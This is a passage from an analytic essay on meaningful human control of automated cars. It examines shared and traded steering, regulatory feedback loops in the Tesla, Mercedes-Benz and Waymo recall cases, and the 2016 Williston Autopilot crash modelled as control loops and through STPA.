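The confirmed link makes sense in a control loop because opposing forces act as an error signal between what the driver wants and what the software is doing. They can therefore show when tracking fails during a particular manoeuvre. The absence of opposing forces is much weaker evidence that tracking is working, since a sleeping driver never fights the wheel. The software in this experiment also could not understand anyone, because it followed the same kind of recorded path whatever the driver intended. The researchers point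 out that careful tuning could make drivers feel understood by a car that does not adapt to them.

The researchers had expected felt responsibility to be associated with the number of takeovers and the distance from the recorded path, but it was associated with neither. This fits Suryana's conclusion that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The experiment, part of his dissertation, could not establish that conclusion by itself, because it had only 24 participants, asked one question about feeling responsible and did not measure whether anyone could trace responsibility for the outcome.

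A better argument for the same conclusion compares two drivers who steer away from the motorcyclist at the same moment and with the same force. One knows that the system can miss motorcycles and regards watching for them as part of the job. The other was startled and thinks that the manufacturer is responsible for whatever the car does. Recordings of the two would be identical, yet only the first driver meets the tracing condition. To tell them apart, somebody has to ask them what they understood, preferably before a crash gives them a reason to distort their answers.

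Using drivers' feeling of responsibility as a design target would also be dangerous. In the exploratory results, drivers seemed to feel more responsible when they reacted later under shared control or pushed harder under traded control. A car that produced more near-misses might therefore make drivers feel more responsible.

### Sharing control or handing it over

To see how the two modes differ, suppose the software pushes the wheel to the right, towards the motorcyclist, with a torque of 1 newton metre while the driver pushes it to the left.

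| Driver's push to the left | Shared control | Traded control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 to the right | 1 to the right |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to the right | 0.8 to the left |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to the left | 1.5 to the left |

Shared control changes smoothly, but a driver who pushes too gently still moves towards the motorcyclist. Traded control gives full authority to a light push, but the force on the wheel jumps from about 1 rightward to 0.2 leftward as the driver's push passes 0.2. Several participants found takeovers abrupt in traded control and had to readjust afterwards. One felt less responsible in shared control because the wheel forced him into certain moves.

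That last complaint matters for tracing because, when two forces add up, neither the driver nor an investigator can easily tell whose decision a movement was. A recorder could store both forces, but it would not show whether a driver who gave way to the software was persuaded by it or too weak to resist. Traded control leaves a clearer record of who was steering, but that record can mislead, since it would show the driver in control from the first touch even if that touch came a second before an unavoidable collision.

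For a level 2 car, the case for shared control is stronger. The driver has to supervise anyway, and feeling through the wheel what the software is about to do makes that easier than watching for it. Continuous steering should also slow the loss of skill that Heikoop and colleagues describe, though an experiment with about 14 minutes of driving per person was too short to test this. The comparison somewhat favored shared control, because traded control had no alerts. Sekadakis and Yannis's results suggest that alerts would have shortened reaction times considerably, at least for failures the software could detect.

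Sharing control throughout the drive defeats the purpose of a level 3 car, because people use one so that they can do something else. The handover cannot be avoided, but shared control could make it gradual. The car could alert the driver, share the steering for a while, and withdraw its own force once the driver was steering steadily. The alert would have to come early enough for the slowest drivers to respond.

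The experiment also leaves out cases in which the driver is wrong. In every automated run, the car was heading for a motorcyclist and the driver had good reason to overrule the software. If a driver starts to change lanes towards a motorcyclist in the blind spot, traded control of this kind lets the driver take over at a touch. Shared control resists the driver's steering, and although participants disliked that resistance, it might save the rider in this case.

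## Designers and regulators as slow outer loops

A driver who keeps missing a car's warnings can practise taking over, but only the manufacturer can make the warnings come earlier, and a regulator may have to require this. Calvert and colleagues' 2023 framework therefore extends the control loops beyond the car to the people who design it, regulate it or complain about it.

They first place people, vehicles and infrastructure on the proximity scale. Vehicles and infrastructure have only the reasons that people have built into them.

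| | Distal | Proximal |
|---|---|---|
| People who exercise control | Policymakers, designers | Drivers |
| Where people's reasons enter the vehicle | Operational design domain, vehicle law | What the software optimises, and within what limits |
| What exercises control in the vehicle | Messages from other vehicles and traffic centres | Driver-assistance systems |
| Where people's reasons enter the infrastructure | Road design and condition, guidelines for roads that support automation | Settings of digital traffic systems |
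| What exercises control from the infrastructure | Traffic management centres, wireless messages | Traffic signals, road markings, signs |

Calvert and colleagues concede that some of these positions are debatable but think little depends on them. As the Mars rover example showed, a position on the scale does not indicate speed. A traffic management centre is distal but could redirect a car within seconds. Changing a lane marking, which is proximal, takes a road crew. Calvert and colleagues call the framework "a static representation of a dynamic system" and add a second diagram to show the process.

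### How a bad encounter changes the next trip

At the centre of the process diagram is a vehicle with two possible controllers, the driving software and a human driver. The loop around them runs as follows:

1. The car meets other road users and the infrastructure, and people judge the result as desirable or undesirable.
2. News of an undesirable result reaches the vehicle's designers, the public or both.
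3. Public pressure leads regulators to investigate or to change the rules.
4. The designers change the software, or somebody trains the driver.
5. The changed car or driver goes back into traffic.

Society's values and laws supply the reference, crashes and complaints are the measurement, and updates, recalls, rules and training are the corrections.

The diagram includes two ways of changing the car or the driver. In *implicit proximal updating*, the driver or the software learns from experience on the road. In *explicit distal updating*, somebody outside the car deliberately changes one of them, for example through a recall or a training course. Calvert and colleagues leave out the other two combinations because designers cannot rely on them. A driver who sets a speed limiter makes an explicit proximal change. A road rebuilt for other reasons might happen to suit automated cars, which would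 be an implicit distal change.

They present implicit updating as a way to increase meaningful human control, but it can also reduce it. The Tesla users Suryana studied were more careful with the system they trusted less. After a hundred uneventful trips, a driver may have learned mainly that watching the road is unnecessary.

Explicit updating has its own risk because it changes a machine that someone has already learned to use. Calvert and colleagues discuss the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots did not know the aircraft had a new automatic control system. Likewise, a software update can improve a car's tracking but weaken tracing unless the driver also learns what has changed.

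Training seems worthwhile. In an experiment by Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), which Calvert and colleagues cite, drivers who had only an operating manual took almost ten times as long as drivers with specific training to give the road their full attention. This result is also evidence against the lenient reading of tracing, which holds that a manual in the car is enough.

The boundary between the two kinds of updating is less clear for software. A company can collect experience from thousands of cars, use it to train a new version outside the cars, and send that version to all of them. This is probably better for tracing than a car that retrains itself, since somebody has to approve the new version and can answer for that decision. Calvert and colleagues also worry that training may reward a narrow result, such as detecting objects accurately, so they want the software to have a built-in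 check against a basic set of human reasons.

### The safety buffer

Designers can only approximate what people want from a car. Calvert and colleagues therefore suggest adding a safety buffer, b:

system's reasons → human reasons + b

The arrow means that the first should approach the second. This is a design principle written as an equation, since reasons are not numbers. The buffer could be extra time for a handover or a request for the driver to confirm an action.

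If designers expect drivers to need 8 seconds to take over and add a 4-second buffer, a car travelling at 100 km/h has to warn them 333 metres before the problem instead of 222. To cover the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's range, the buffer would have to be 18 seconds.

Extra time for a handover is easy to justify when the car can detect the problem in advance. Other buffers protect one person by reducing another's safety margin. On a narrow street, giving a cyclist an extra half metre brings the car half a metre closer to oncoming traffic. A confirmation request guards against a mistaken action but delays a correct one. Designers therefore have to decide whose reasons the buffer protects, because the formula does not specify this.

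### Mercedes-Benz and Tesla

Calvert and colleagues test the diagram on screens that could distract drivers. At the end of 2020, Tesla began allowing video games on the central screen while the car was moving. Tesla said the games were only for passengers, but nothing stopped a driver from playing while the car steered itself. In late 2021, after critical press coverage, the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars. Within about a week, Tesla issued an update that locked the games whenever the car was moving.

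In the same year, Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and web pages while being driven. The company reported itself to NHTSA, recalled the cars and changed the software.

In the diagram, feedback in the Mercedes-Benz case goes from the road directly to the designers and back to the car. In the Tesla case, it goes from the road to the press and the public, then to the regulator, NHTSA, and then to the designers. This longer route took about a year, but nearly all of that time passed before NHTSA opened its investigation, after which the correction took days.

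The companies' willingness to correct themselves does not fully explain the difference between the two cases. Mercedes-Benz had never meant its screens to work that way, so its engineers found an error when they measured the screens against their own reference. Tesla's screens worked as Tesla intended, so an engineer comparing the car with its specification would have found no error, and someone outside the company had to change the reference. Even in a conscientious company, self-correction works well for departures from the reference but badly when the reference itself is the problem.

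Neither update dealt with the underlying problem of inattention, since a locked screen does not give a driver more to do.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

A driverless taxi has no human driver's control loop, only those of the software, the company and the regulators. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone, and on 19 April five cars did the same. Waymo described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that manufacturers submit for every recall. The company's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of closures.

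On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, so the restriction had either ended by then or did not cover that area. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards.

An automated car that drives into a coned-off lane may have failed at tracking in either of two ways. If it does not recognise the cones, the road authority's reason never reaches its planner. If it recognises them and still drives through, the reason reaches the planner but is outweighed. Mecacci and colleagues' pyramid puts the road authority at the top, and a coned-off lane is about as plain an instruction as a road authority can give. The closure should outrank an ordinary preference about where to drive, but not everything, since human drivers might still enter a closed lane to escape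 a pile-up.

The table sets out the two rounds of correction that followed.

| Step | After the May events | After the autumn events |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 May: seven cars | 1 October to 6 November: eight cases; 9 November: three more cars |
| First halt to freeway driving | 19 May, by Waymo | 11 November, by California; by 17 November, by Waymo nationwide |
| Decision to recall | 8 June | By 19 November |
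| Report to NHTSA | 12 June | 19 November |
| Correction | New software, 16 to 29 June | Update on 6 November; further remedy still in development on 30 November |
| Return to freeways | From 25 June | None by 30 November |
| Sign that the correction had failed | New cases from October | Three cars on 9 November |

In May, Waymo took one day to stop freeway driving, 21 to decide on a recall, 25 to report it (dated from NHTSA's acknowledgement), 29 to begin correcting the software and 42 to finish. The slow part of the loop did little harm because freeway driving stopped for 37 days, so the cars could not enter a closed freeway lane while the engineers worked on the problem.

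The June software acted at several of Michon's levels. It slowed the car when there were signs of a construction zone (operational) and gave such zones more priority over other hazards (tactical). Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, which affects route choice (strategic).

Waymo's chronology gives no date for a check that the new software worked. The company may well have tested it before returning the cars to the road, but the evidence that it was inadequate came from incidents there. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo's November recall papers list at least eight further cases between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three more cars entered a closure on 9 November, a date that *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls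 On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes from the same papers.

This time the cars stayed on the freeways between incidents. Counting from 1 October, up to 41 days passed before anyone stopped them, compared with one day in May, perhaps because seven cars in a day are hard to overlook, while eight cases over five weeks look like separate problems.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits in the state, stopped the company's freeway driving on 11 November, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The DMV also cited a car that appeared to try to get round a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. The restriction stays in place until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action.

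The date of the incident is uncertain. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, not 9 November. If these were the same cars, an entry on 5 November would not be evidence about an update made on 6 November. KQED's report of 17 November puts the incident in the previous week, which fits 9 November.

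California's order did not apply elsewhere, and Waymo also allowed freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). News of the nationwide pause came six days after the order took effect. During those six days, anyone working on a freeway in those cities depended on Waymo's decision.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes. It had no permanent fix, and Waymo kept the cars off freeways as an interim remedy. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. The second recall followed a collision at an intersection, where a car had stopped at a police officer's direction but did not stay stopped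 after something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November, 13 days before filing the recall.

### A regulator checking the correction

The Waymo case fits the process diagram, but it also shows the regulator's route enclosing the designers' route, whereas Calvert and colleagues draw the two side by side, as alternatives. In November the DMV acted because Waymo's earlier corrections had not prevented a recurrence, so it was measuring the performance of Waymo's own loop. This arrangement is closer to the nested loops inside the car, where an outer loop intervenes when the inner one cannot reach its target.

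The diagram also has a single box for government, but this case involved two authorities with different powers. The DMV could bar Waymo from freeways within days, but only in California. NHTSA's recall system covers the whole country, but in both rounds the agency was notified after someone had halted the cars.

NHTSA is now examining another of Waymo's corrections. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes how, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covered software released before 5 November, so the correction came 44 days after the event. About a year later, Claims Journal reports, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a fix, apparently the same one, had failed. Most of the violations under examination happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. NHTSA therefore took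 several times longer to check the correction than Waymo took to make it.

A loop of this kind can also be fast. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road that it could not cross, and Waymo changed its operations the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. Keeping cars away from a kind of place takes hours, while making them able to handle it takes weeks and confirming that they can takes longer.

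### Remote staff

People who can act within minutes could fill the gap between a car that reacts in a fraction of a second and a committee that meets the next day. Calvert and colleagues draw this lesson from driverless metros, where staff in control rooms monitor the trains continuously, and from unmanned ships, which operators on shore can take over. They want similar centres for cars to deal with failures and unplanned events.

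Waymo has such staff, and as part of the June remedy it made more "Remote Assistance" available when a car enters a freeway construction zone. This wording implies that staff help only after the car has made the mistake. At 65 mph (105 km/h) a car covers 29 metres per second, so if a helper needed ten seconds to look at the pictures and respond, the car would already be 290 metres into the zone. The helper could still get the car out safely, but would be too late to protect a worker near the first cone.

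Remote staff could do more to help cars that reach a closure later. Of the 13 entries in April and May, 12 happened on two days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, while human drivers are less likely to because their habits vary. If the first entry alerted someone who could close that stretch of road to the whole fleet, the loop delay would fall from a day to minutes. Waymo's report gives no times of day, so it is unclear how many of the 12 entries this would have prevented.

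California has created a loop of roughly this speed for emergencies. Under rules adopted in April 2026, emergency officials can electronically ask a manufacturer to keep its cars out of an area, and the cars must leave or avoid it within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Letting road crews send similar requests would address the freeway closures more directly than improving the cars' ability to recognize cones.

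Remote staff also have to meet the tracing condition. If the company expects a remote helper to catch errors that nobody could catch in ten seconds, the helper faces the same problem as a driver at level 2.

### Who reports and who answers

The driver of a privately owned level 2 car is the obvious person to blame, even when that is unfair. For Waymo's cars, most duties fall on one company, which designed the driving system, owns every recalled vehicle, holds the permits and files the recall reports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the April rules as a comprehensive update. They strengthen the state's oversight by allowing it to issue citations against autonomous vehicles and to restrict or suspend permits. The state has already used its strongest power against Cruise, another driverless-taxi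 company, which lost its permits for both driverless testing and deployment, according to the California State Assembly.

This closes much of the gap in public accountability, because the authorities know whom to ask. It does not by itself satisfy tracing, which requires a person and not only a company. Waymo's chronology lists a Field Safety Committee and a Safety Board. One of their members may have both understood in June what the new software could and could not do and accepted responsibility for sending the cars back. But a committee can also split the understanding and the responsibility between different members, as with the programmers and commanders whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe.

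The company also supplies most of the measurements. Waymo found the school-bus error through its own monitoring, and the recall chronologies are its own accounts. Outside observers have much less to go on, mainly what police, road crews and passing drivers happen to see. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that one of the incidents behind the DMV's order, the attempt to pass the police traffic break, had become a viral video. An outer loop that depends on the controlled party for its measurements also needs an independent source.

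Calvert and colleagues complain that regulators tend to be either very restrictive or too open to business, with few checks. They want the law to require every manufacturer to have an enforceable action plan for meaningful human control. Given the Waymo case, such a plan would be most useful if it specified how soon the company must restrict its cars after a repeated failure and what it must show before lifting the restriction. Without these details, a manufacturer could meet the requirement just by writing a good document.

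### Correcting afterwards and setting limits beforehand

A loop that responds only to harm gives weak control, because someone has to be hurt before the error signal appears, and the correction benefits other people. It seems wrong to call this "control" over the car that caused the harm, since nobody could have changed what that car did.

The outer loop can respond to warning signs as well as injuries, provided that somebody records them and treats them as errors rather than lucky escapes. Waymo's closed-lane events hurt nobody but led to two recalls and a ban.

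Designers and regulators also act in advance. California requires manufacturers to test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy. The minimum for light vehicles is 50,000 miles in each phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The DMV also approves the operational design domain, and on 21 November 2025 it approved a larger one for Waymo in Northern California, according to a document published by the state's utilities regulator, the CPUC.

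Testing of this length can catch only common failures. Suppose that a car enters a closed lane once in a million miles, and that these errors occur independently. The chance of seeing none in 50,000 miles is

e^(−50,000 ÷ 1,000,000) = e^(−0.05) = 0.95

The car would pass without showing the fault 19 times out of 20. In a fleet that drove a million freeway miles a week, the fault would appear about once a week. Some faults will therefore have to be found and corrected on public roads after the car is approved.

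Limits on where a car may go are stronger, if the car can reliably keep to them. Calvert and colleagues point to driverless metros, which numbered 64 in 42 cities in 2018. They know of no major accident on these systems caused primarily by a failure of the automation, and they credit separate tracks and central control rooms. Unlike a metro train, a car can leave its domain, and a rule against entering closed lanes depends on the same recognition of cones that had failed. A ban on freeways is cruder, but the car can obey it with a map even when its cameras misread the road.

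Under the cruder limit, passengers lose quick routes, and some may switch to cars with human drivers. Rivers cites Waymo's figure that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, though this does not show how they compare near roadworks. A regulator that always chose the widest ban would sometimes make the roads more dangerous.

It is also hard to say what should end the ban. A fortnight without a case might not show that the problem had been fixed. Eight cases in 37 days is one every four or five days, so if nothing had improved and the cases were independent, the chance of a fortnight without one, with the same amount of driving, would be about 5 per cent. But if the November papers list every case, Waymo's cars had at least 98 days without one after they returned to the freeways in June. Roadworks, traffic and software all change, so a correction that worked in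 summer can fail in autumn. The DMV's order covers Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). That appears to leave one way to collect better evidence on the freeways, which is to put a human driver back behind the wheel.

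## What a block diagram shows that prose leaves out

A human driver behind the wheel adds little safety unless he is watching the road. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck that was turning left across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Philosophers have used the crash to explain meaningful human control, and US investigators reconstructed much of it to the second, so we can describe it first in prose and then as a set of control loops.

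### The crash in prose

According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, Tesla argued that the car had behaved within its limits and that the driver had failed to monitor it despite several warnings. They first reply that the driver may have had no training in supervising a partly automated car, and may not have known how poorly he would do it. The name "Autopilot", or a lack of experience, may also have weakened his sense that he was responsible for whatever the car did. If so, he did not fully meet the tracing condition and was not fully to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the crash only a sentence in their 2018 paper, so most of this argument probably comes from a white paper that Santoni de Sio wrote for the Dutch government in 2016.

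The second reply concerns tracking. The car would have responded to the brake pedal, but it did not serve the driver's plan to arrive safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a "control gap", in which neither the driver nor the car was carrying out that plan. The car did not detect the truck or, earlier, that the driver was in no state to step in.

This account gives no exact times, and it does not say what the car measured in place of the driver's attention.

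### The same crash as nested loops

The table takes the facts from *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and arranges them as loops. The NTSB is a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

| Loop | Reference | Measurement | Correction | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
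| Speed and lane | 74 mph (119 km/h), middle of the lane | Speed, lane markings, vehicles ahead | Motor, brakes, steering | Continuous |
| Avoiding hazards | The driver's wish to arrive safely | Nothing that registered the truck | Braking or steering, by car or driver | No correction |
| Keeping the driver attentive | Hands on the wheel | Turning force on the wheel | Warnings, then a stop | 1 to 5 minutes to the first warning |
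| Staying on suitable roads | Owner's manual: roads with entry and exit ramps | Map, satellite positioning, camera | Left to the driver | No correction |
| Regulating the design | The car works as designed | Crash data | Software update | 139 days |

The speed loop held the 74 mph the driver had set until the car hit the truck's trailer, but nothing corrected for the truck. The two drivers could first have seen each other 10.4 seconds before the impact. About 9.7 seconds before the impact, the road began to slope down, and the motor eased off to hold the speed.

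Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that the system mistook the truck for a piece of the sky. The NTSB found no sign that the system had detected the truck, and concluded that its design did not cover crossing traffic. A system that misclassifies trucks needs a better classifier, but one that cannot handle crossing traffic needs either a new capability or roads without crossings.

Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel, six of which were followed by a chime. A second, louder chime never sounded, so the driver had evidently touched the wheel each time before it was due.

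Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that the driver did not react to the car's requests to stay alert. This is right in the sense that he did not stay alert, but he did touch the wheel, which was the only response the car could measure. Each touch cancelled the alarm and restarted the timer. The NTSB called force on the wheel a poor measure of attention, because driving is a visual task and a hand on the wheel does not show where the driver is looking.

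This also weakens the philosophers' proposed remedy, a car that slows down and stops when its driver does not respond. The Tesla already had a version of this. If a driver ignored every warning, the car would stop in its lane and switch on its hazard lights. It never did so at Williston because the driver's touches kept resetting the warning sequence. Stopping in the emergency lane would be safer, but it would not have made the stop more likely to begin. The car first needed a different way to monitor the driver, such as the head-tracking camera Cadillac fitted to one of its 2018 models.

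**The delay.** In 10.4 seconds at 33 metres per second, the car covered 345 metres. If it could brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 78 metres to stop, so the driver had to start braking within

(345 − 78) ÷ 33 = 8.1 seconds

of the first possible sight. The real margin was smaller, because a witness saw the car come over the rise before the truck began to turn. The NTSB still concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

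The warnings worked on a different time scale. The driver's last input, raising the cruise speed, came 111 seconds before the impact. The table assumes that the hands-off clock also started then, and compares the software in the car with two later rules.

| Rule | First warning after | Time of first warning |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the crashed car | 1 to 5 minutes | Between 51 seconds before the impact and 189 seconds after it |
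| Tesla's update of September 2016, no vehicle ahead | 2 minutes | 9 seconds after the impact |
| UN regulation for Europe, due in 2018 | 15 seconds | 96 seconds before the impact |

The starting point is an assumption, because the car may have last felt the driver's hands earlier. But wherever the count starts, a check made every few minutes can't protect against a danger that lasts ten seconds. Tesla's first correction shortened the delay, but it was still far too long. Even the European rule, which would have switched off the automated steering after a minute without hands, might only have prompted the driver to touch the wheel again.

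The car had a target speed, a target position in the lane and a check for hands on the wheel, but no component had safe arrival as its target. Only the driver had that target, and the NTSB could not establish why he was not watching. Here the prose account is at least as good as the diagram, because an analyst will notice the missing target only after deciding that a car should have it.

Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps, but the crash happened on US Highway 27A, which has ordinary junctions. The car could identify the type of road, and it classed this one as "preferred", but Tesla had not connected that information to anything that would switch Autopilot off. A block diagram would show this as a measurement with no arrow leading out of it. Board member Christopher Hart added that the manual's wording was ambiguous and that very few owners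 read manuals anyway.

The truck driver had a duty to give way, and the NTSB listed his failure to do so first in its statement of probable cause. He controlled another loop and had about as much time to see the Tesla as its driver had to see him. The philosophers leave him out, as would any diagram that covered only the Tesla. The NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation for radio links between vehicles, which would in effect join the two loops.

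The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 28 June 2016, and Tesla updated its software on 23 September. The update made some warnings appear earlier and locked drivers out of Autopilot after three warnings, but drivers could still use it on any road with adequate lane markings. In January 2017 NHTSA closed the case without identifying a defect trend, though it noted that it had not ruled out a defect. It had found no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed, so comparing them with their design showed no error, as with Tesla's video games.

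The NTSB instead compared the design with the way people were likely to use it. In September 2017 it recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to sense drivers' attention. NHTSA (2018) replied to the recommendations addressed to it 148 days later, on 7 February. On 1 March 2019 another Tesla struck a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The Tesla's driver died (Stanton, 2020). The corrections had not removed the hazard, though one repeat crash does not prove that they achieved nothing.

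### What the second telling added

| Finding | In the prose analysis? |
|---|---|
| The car did not register the truck | Yes, though the 2018 paper describes a misclassification |
| The car measured hands, not attention | Vaguely |
| A touch on the wheel cancelled the safeguard | No |
| The warnings took minutes and the danger lasted seconds | No |
| No component had safe arrival as its reference | Yes |
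| The car could identify the road type but did not act on it | No |
| The truck driver's loop failed too | No |
| The regulator compared the car with its own design | No |
| The driver may not have understood the car or his role | Yes, and the loops leave it out |

The comparison overstates the diagram's advantage. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio wanted general principles for cars that switch between manual and automatic driving, so they needed less detail. The NTSB also found nearly everything in the table without drawing a control loop. Its report is prose, written by people who had the car's data and routinely ask about sensors and timing.

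A paragraph about an inattentive driver can seem complete even if it omits how the car checked his attention or how often. A block diagram of the control loop needs a label on the measurement box and a time on the correction arrow, so an author who cannot supply them can see what still needs investigating.

### STAMP and STPA

Safety engineers have drawn accidents this way for years. Nancy Leveson sets out the main theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in *Engineering a Safer World*. Thomas (2024), in *Intro to Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, describes it as treating accidents as a control problem, not only a failure problem. That suits the Williston crash, in which every part of the car worked as Tesla had designed it to.

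STAMP adds a *process model*, the controller's picture of the thing it controls, to the ordinary feedback loop. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* explains that accidents often happen when this model is wrong. Two process models were wrong at Williston. The software treated a touch on the wheel as a sign that the driver was attentive, and the driver seems to have treated the car as able to handle whatever was on the road.

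Controllers can have controllers of their own, up to managers and regulators. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) arranges controllers vertically by control and authority, whereas Michon's levels classify the tasks of a single driver and the proximity scale classifies reasons. An arrangement by authority better shows who could have stopped whom. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, would sit beside the chain of command rather than at its head.

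STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, turns the theory into a procedure for finding hazards before anyone is hurt. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, wrote a practical guide for people using it on a real project for the first time. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards to prevent, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure.
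3. Identify the control actions that could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause them, such as a false belief, misleading feedback or a failed sensor.

For the third step, the method distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be hazardous. All four fit the Williston crash.

| Hazardous control action | At Williston |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | Neither the car nor the driver brakes |
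| Someone gives an unsafe command | The driver engages Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic |
| A command comes too early or too late | The warning to hold the wheel comes after minutes |
| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The warnings stop at a touch, before the driver has looked up |

An analyst could have listed the crossing truck in such a table before the crash, although the table is easy to fill in afterward. According to the NTSB, NHTSA began a project on tests for automatic braking in 2007 but could not validate tests for vehicles crossing or turning across a car's path. None of the manufacturers that NHTSA later surveyed had designed its braking for such collisions. The industry knew about the gap, and the third step of STPA would have led an analyst to ask who was responsible for covering it.

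Banks, Plant and Stanton (2018), in *Driver error or designer error*, applied a different feedback model to the same crash. They objected that investigators often blame "human error" without asking why people make the errors. In the Perceptual Cycle Model they used, people's expectations guide where they look, and what they see changes those expectations. On this view, every uneventful mile on Autopilot leads a driver to expect less trouble and watch the road less, so he sees less that could change that expectation. The cycle explains this inattention as a product of the design, whereas a list of ignored warnings makes it look like carelessness.

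Tracking and tracing add something to both methods. STPA starts from a list of losses to prevent, and tracking adds the question of whose reasons put them there. Tracking also covers reasons that are not about losses, such as a passenger's wish to take the scenic road. Half of tracing is already in STPA, because a controller with an accurate process model understands what the system can do, but the controller's awareness of their own responsibility is missing. Leveson criticises the search for someone to blame, with good reason if it ends an inquiry early, but tracing also covers whether somebody accepts the duty to act before a crash.

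### The case against diagrams

A block diagram can't settle which reasons *ought* to count, and a car built only to serve its maker's profits could be diagrammed just as neatly as any other. But a diagram can expose the answer that engineers have already built in. On the undivided road that the Tesla driver took first, the car held drivers to 5 mph above the speed limit. On US 27A, where the limit was 65 mph, it would have allowed 90. In a diagram, the road authority's limit would have an arrow into the target speed on the first road but not on the second. Critics could then see where Tesla's engineers had decided that the driver's wishes should override the law, and object to that specific decision.

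A more philosophical complaint is that arrows suggest a chain of causes, whereas tracking is a relation between behaviour and reasons. The Tesla driver had a causal link to the crash, since he set the speed less than two minutes before it, but that does not show that he had meaningful control. The reply is that a loop describes what would happen in many situations, not just what happened once. A reader can therefore test for tracking by using the diagram to ask what the car would have done if the truck had been ahead of it in the same lane, or if the driver had looked away but kept a hand on the wheel.

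The reply is limited because a car can serve a driver's reason without receiving any signal about it. If engineers had built a bridge at the Williston junction, for example, the car would have served the driver's reason for wanting a clear road in this way. A block diagram can show the bridge only as a change to the road the car drives on, and a reader looking for arrows may overlook it.

Diagrams also tempt people to put numbers on values, because engineers usually follow a drawing with equations. This can cause difficulties, as it did with the 2020 overtaking formulas, and Calvert and Mecacci cite a review warning that risk assessments miss ethical risks that nobody can quantify or observe. The boxes can hold words instead, as they do in STPA. At Williston, the useful numbers were seconds, metres and counts of warnings, and people could see from these that a two-minute timer was too slow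 without deciding how much a life was worth.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio regard Michon's three levels as divisions of a continuous space, and real drivers do not work in layers. Even if the boundaries are conventions, drawing the levels separately can be useful because it shows when evidence from one level is used to support a claim about another. For example, holding the steering wheel is an operational act, but Tesla used it as evidence of tactical awareness. In a diagram, this appears as an arrow from the steering wheel to a box labelled "watching the traffic". The argument for separating the levels fails if an author adjusts the facts to fit the boxes, so a diagram needs room for arrows that skip a level.

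The hardest objection to control-loop models is that people revise their goals, while a loop holds to a target. Suppose a driver sets out for a job in another state, decides on the way that it is not worth the journey, and turns for home. She has changed her goal, not corrected an error, and a car that treated the turn as a deviation would be working against her. Part of the answer is that outer loops exist to change the references of inner ones, and tracking requires a system to follow changes in people's reasons. A good diagram therefore shows how a person can replace each reference, and how quickly. But no further loop supplies the new goal at the outermost level, so a diagram can show where the driver's decision enters the system but not how she reached it, which has to be explained in prose.

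### Questions for anyone drawing such a diagram

1. Whose reason does each reference serve, and who decided that this reason should count?
2. Which important reasons have no reference anywhere in the drawing?
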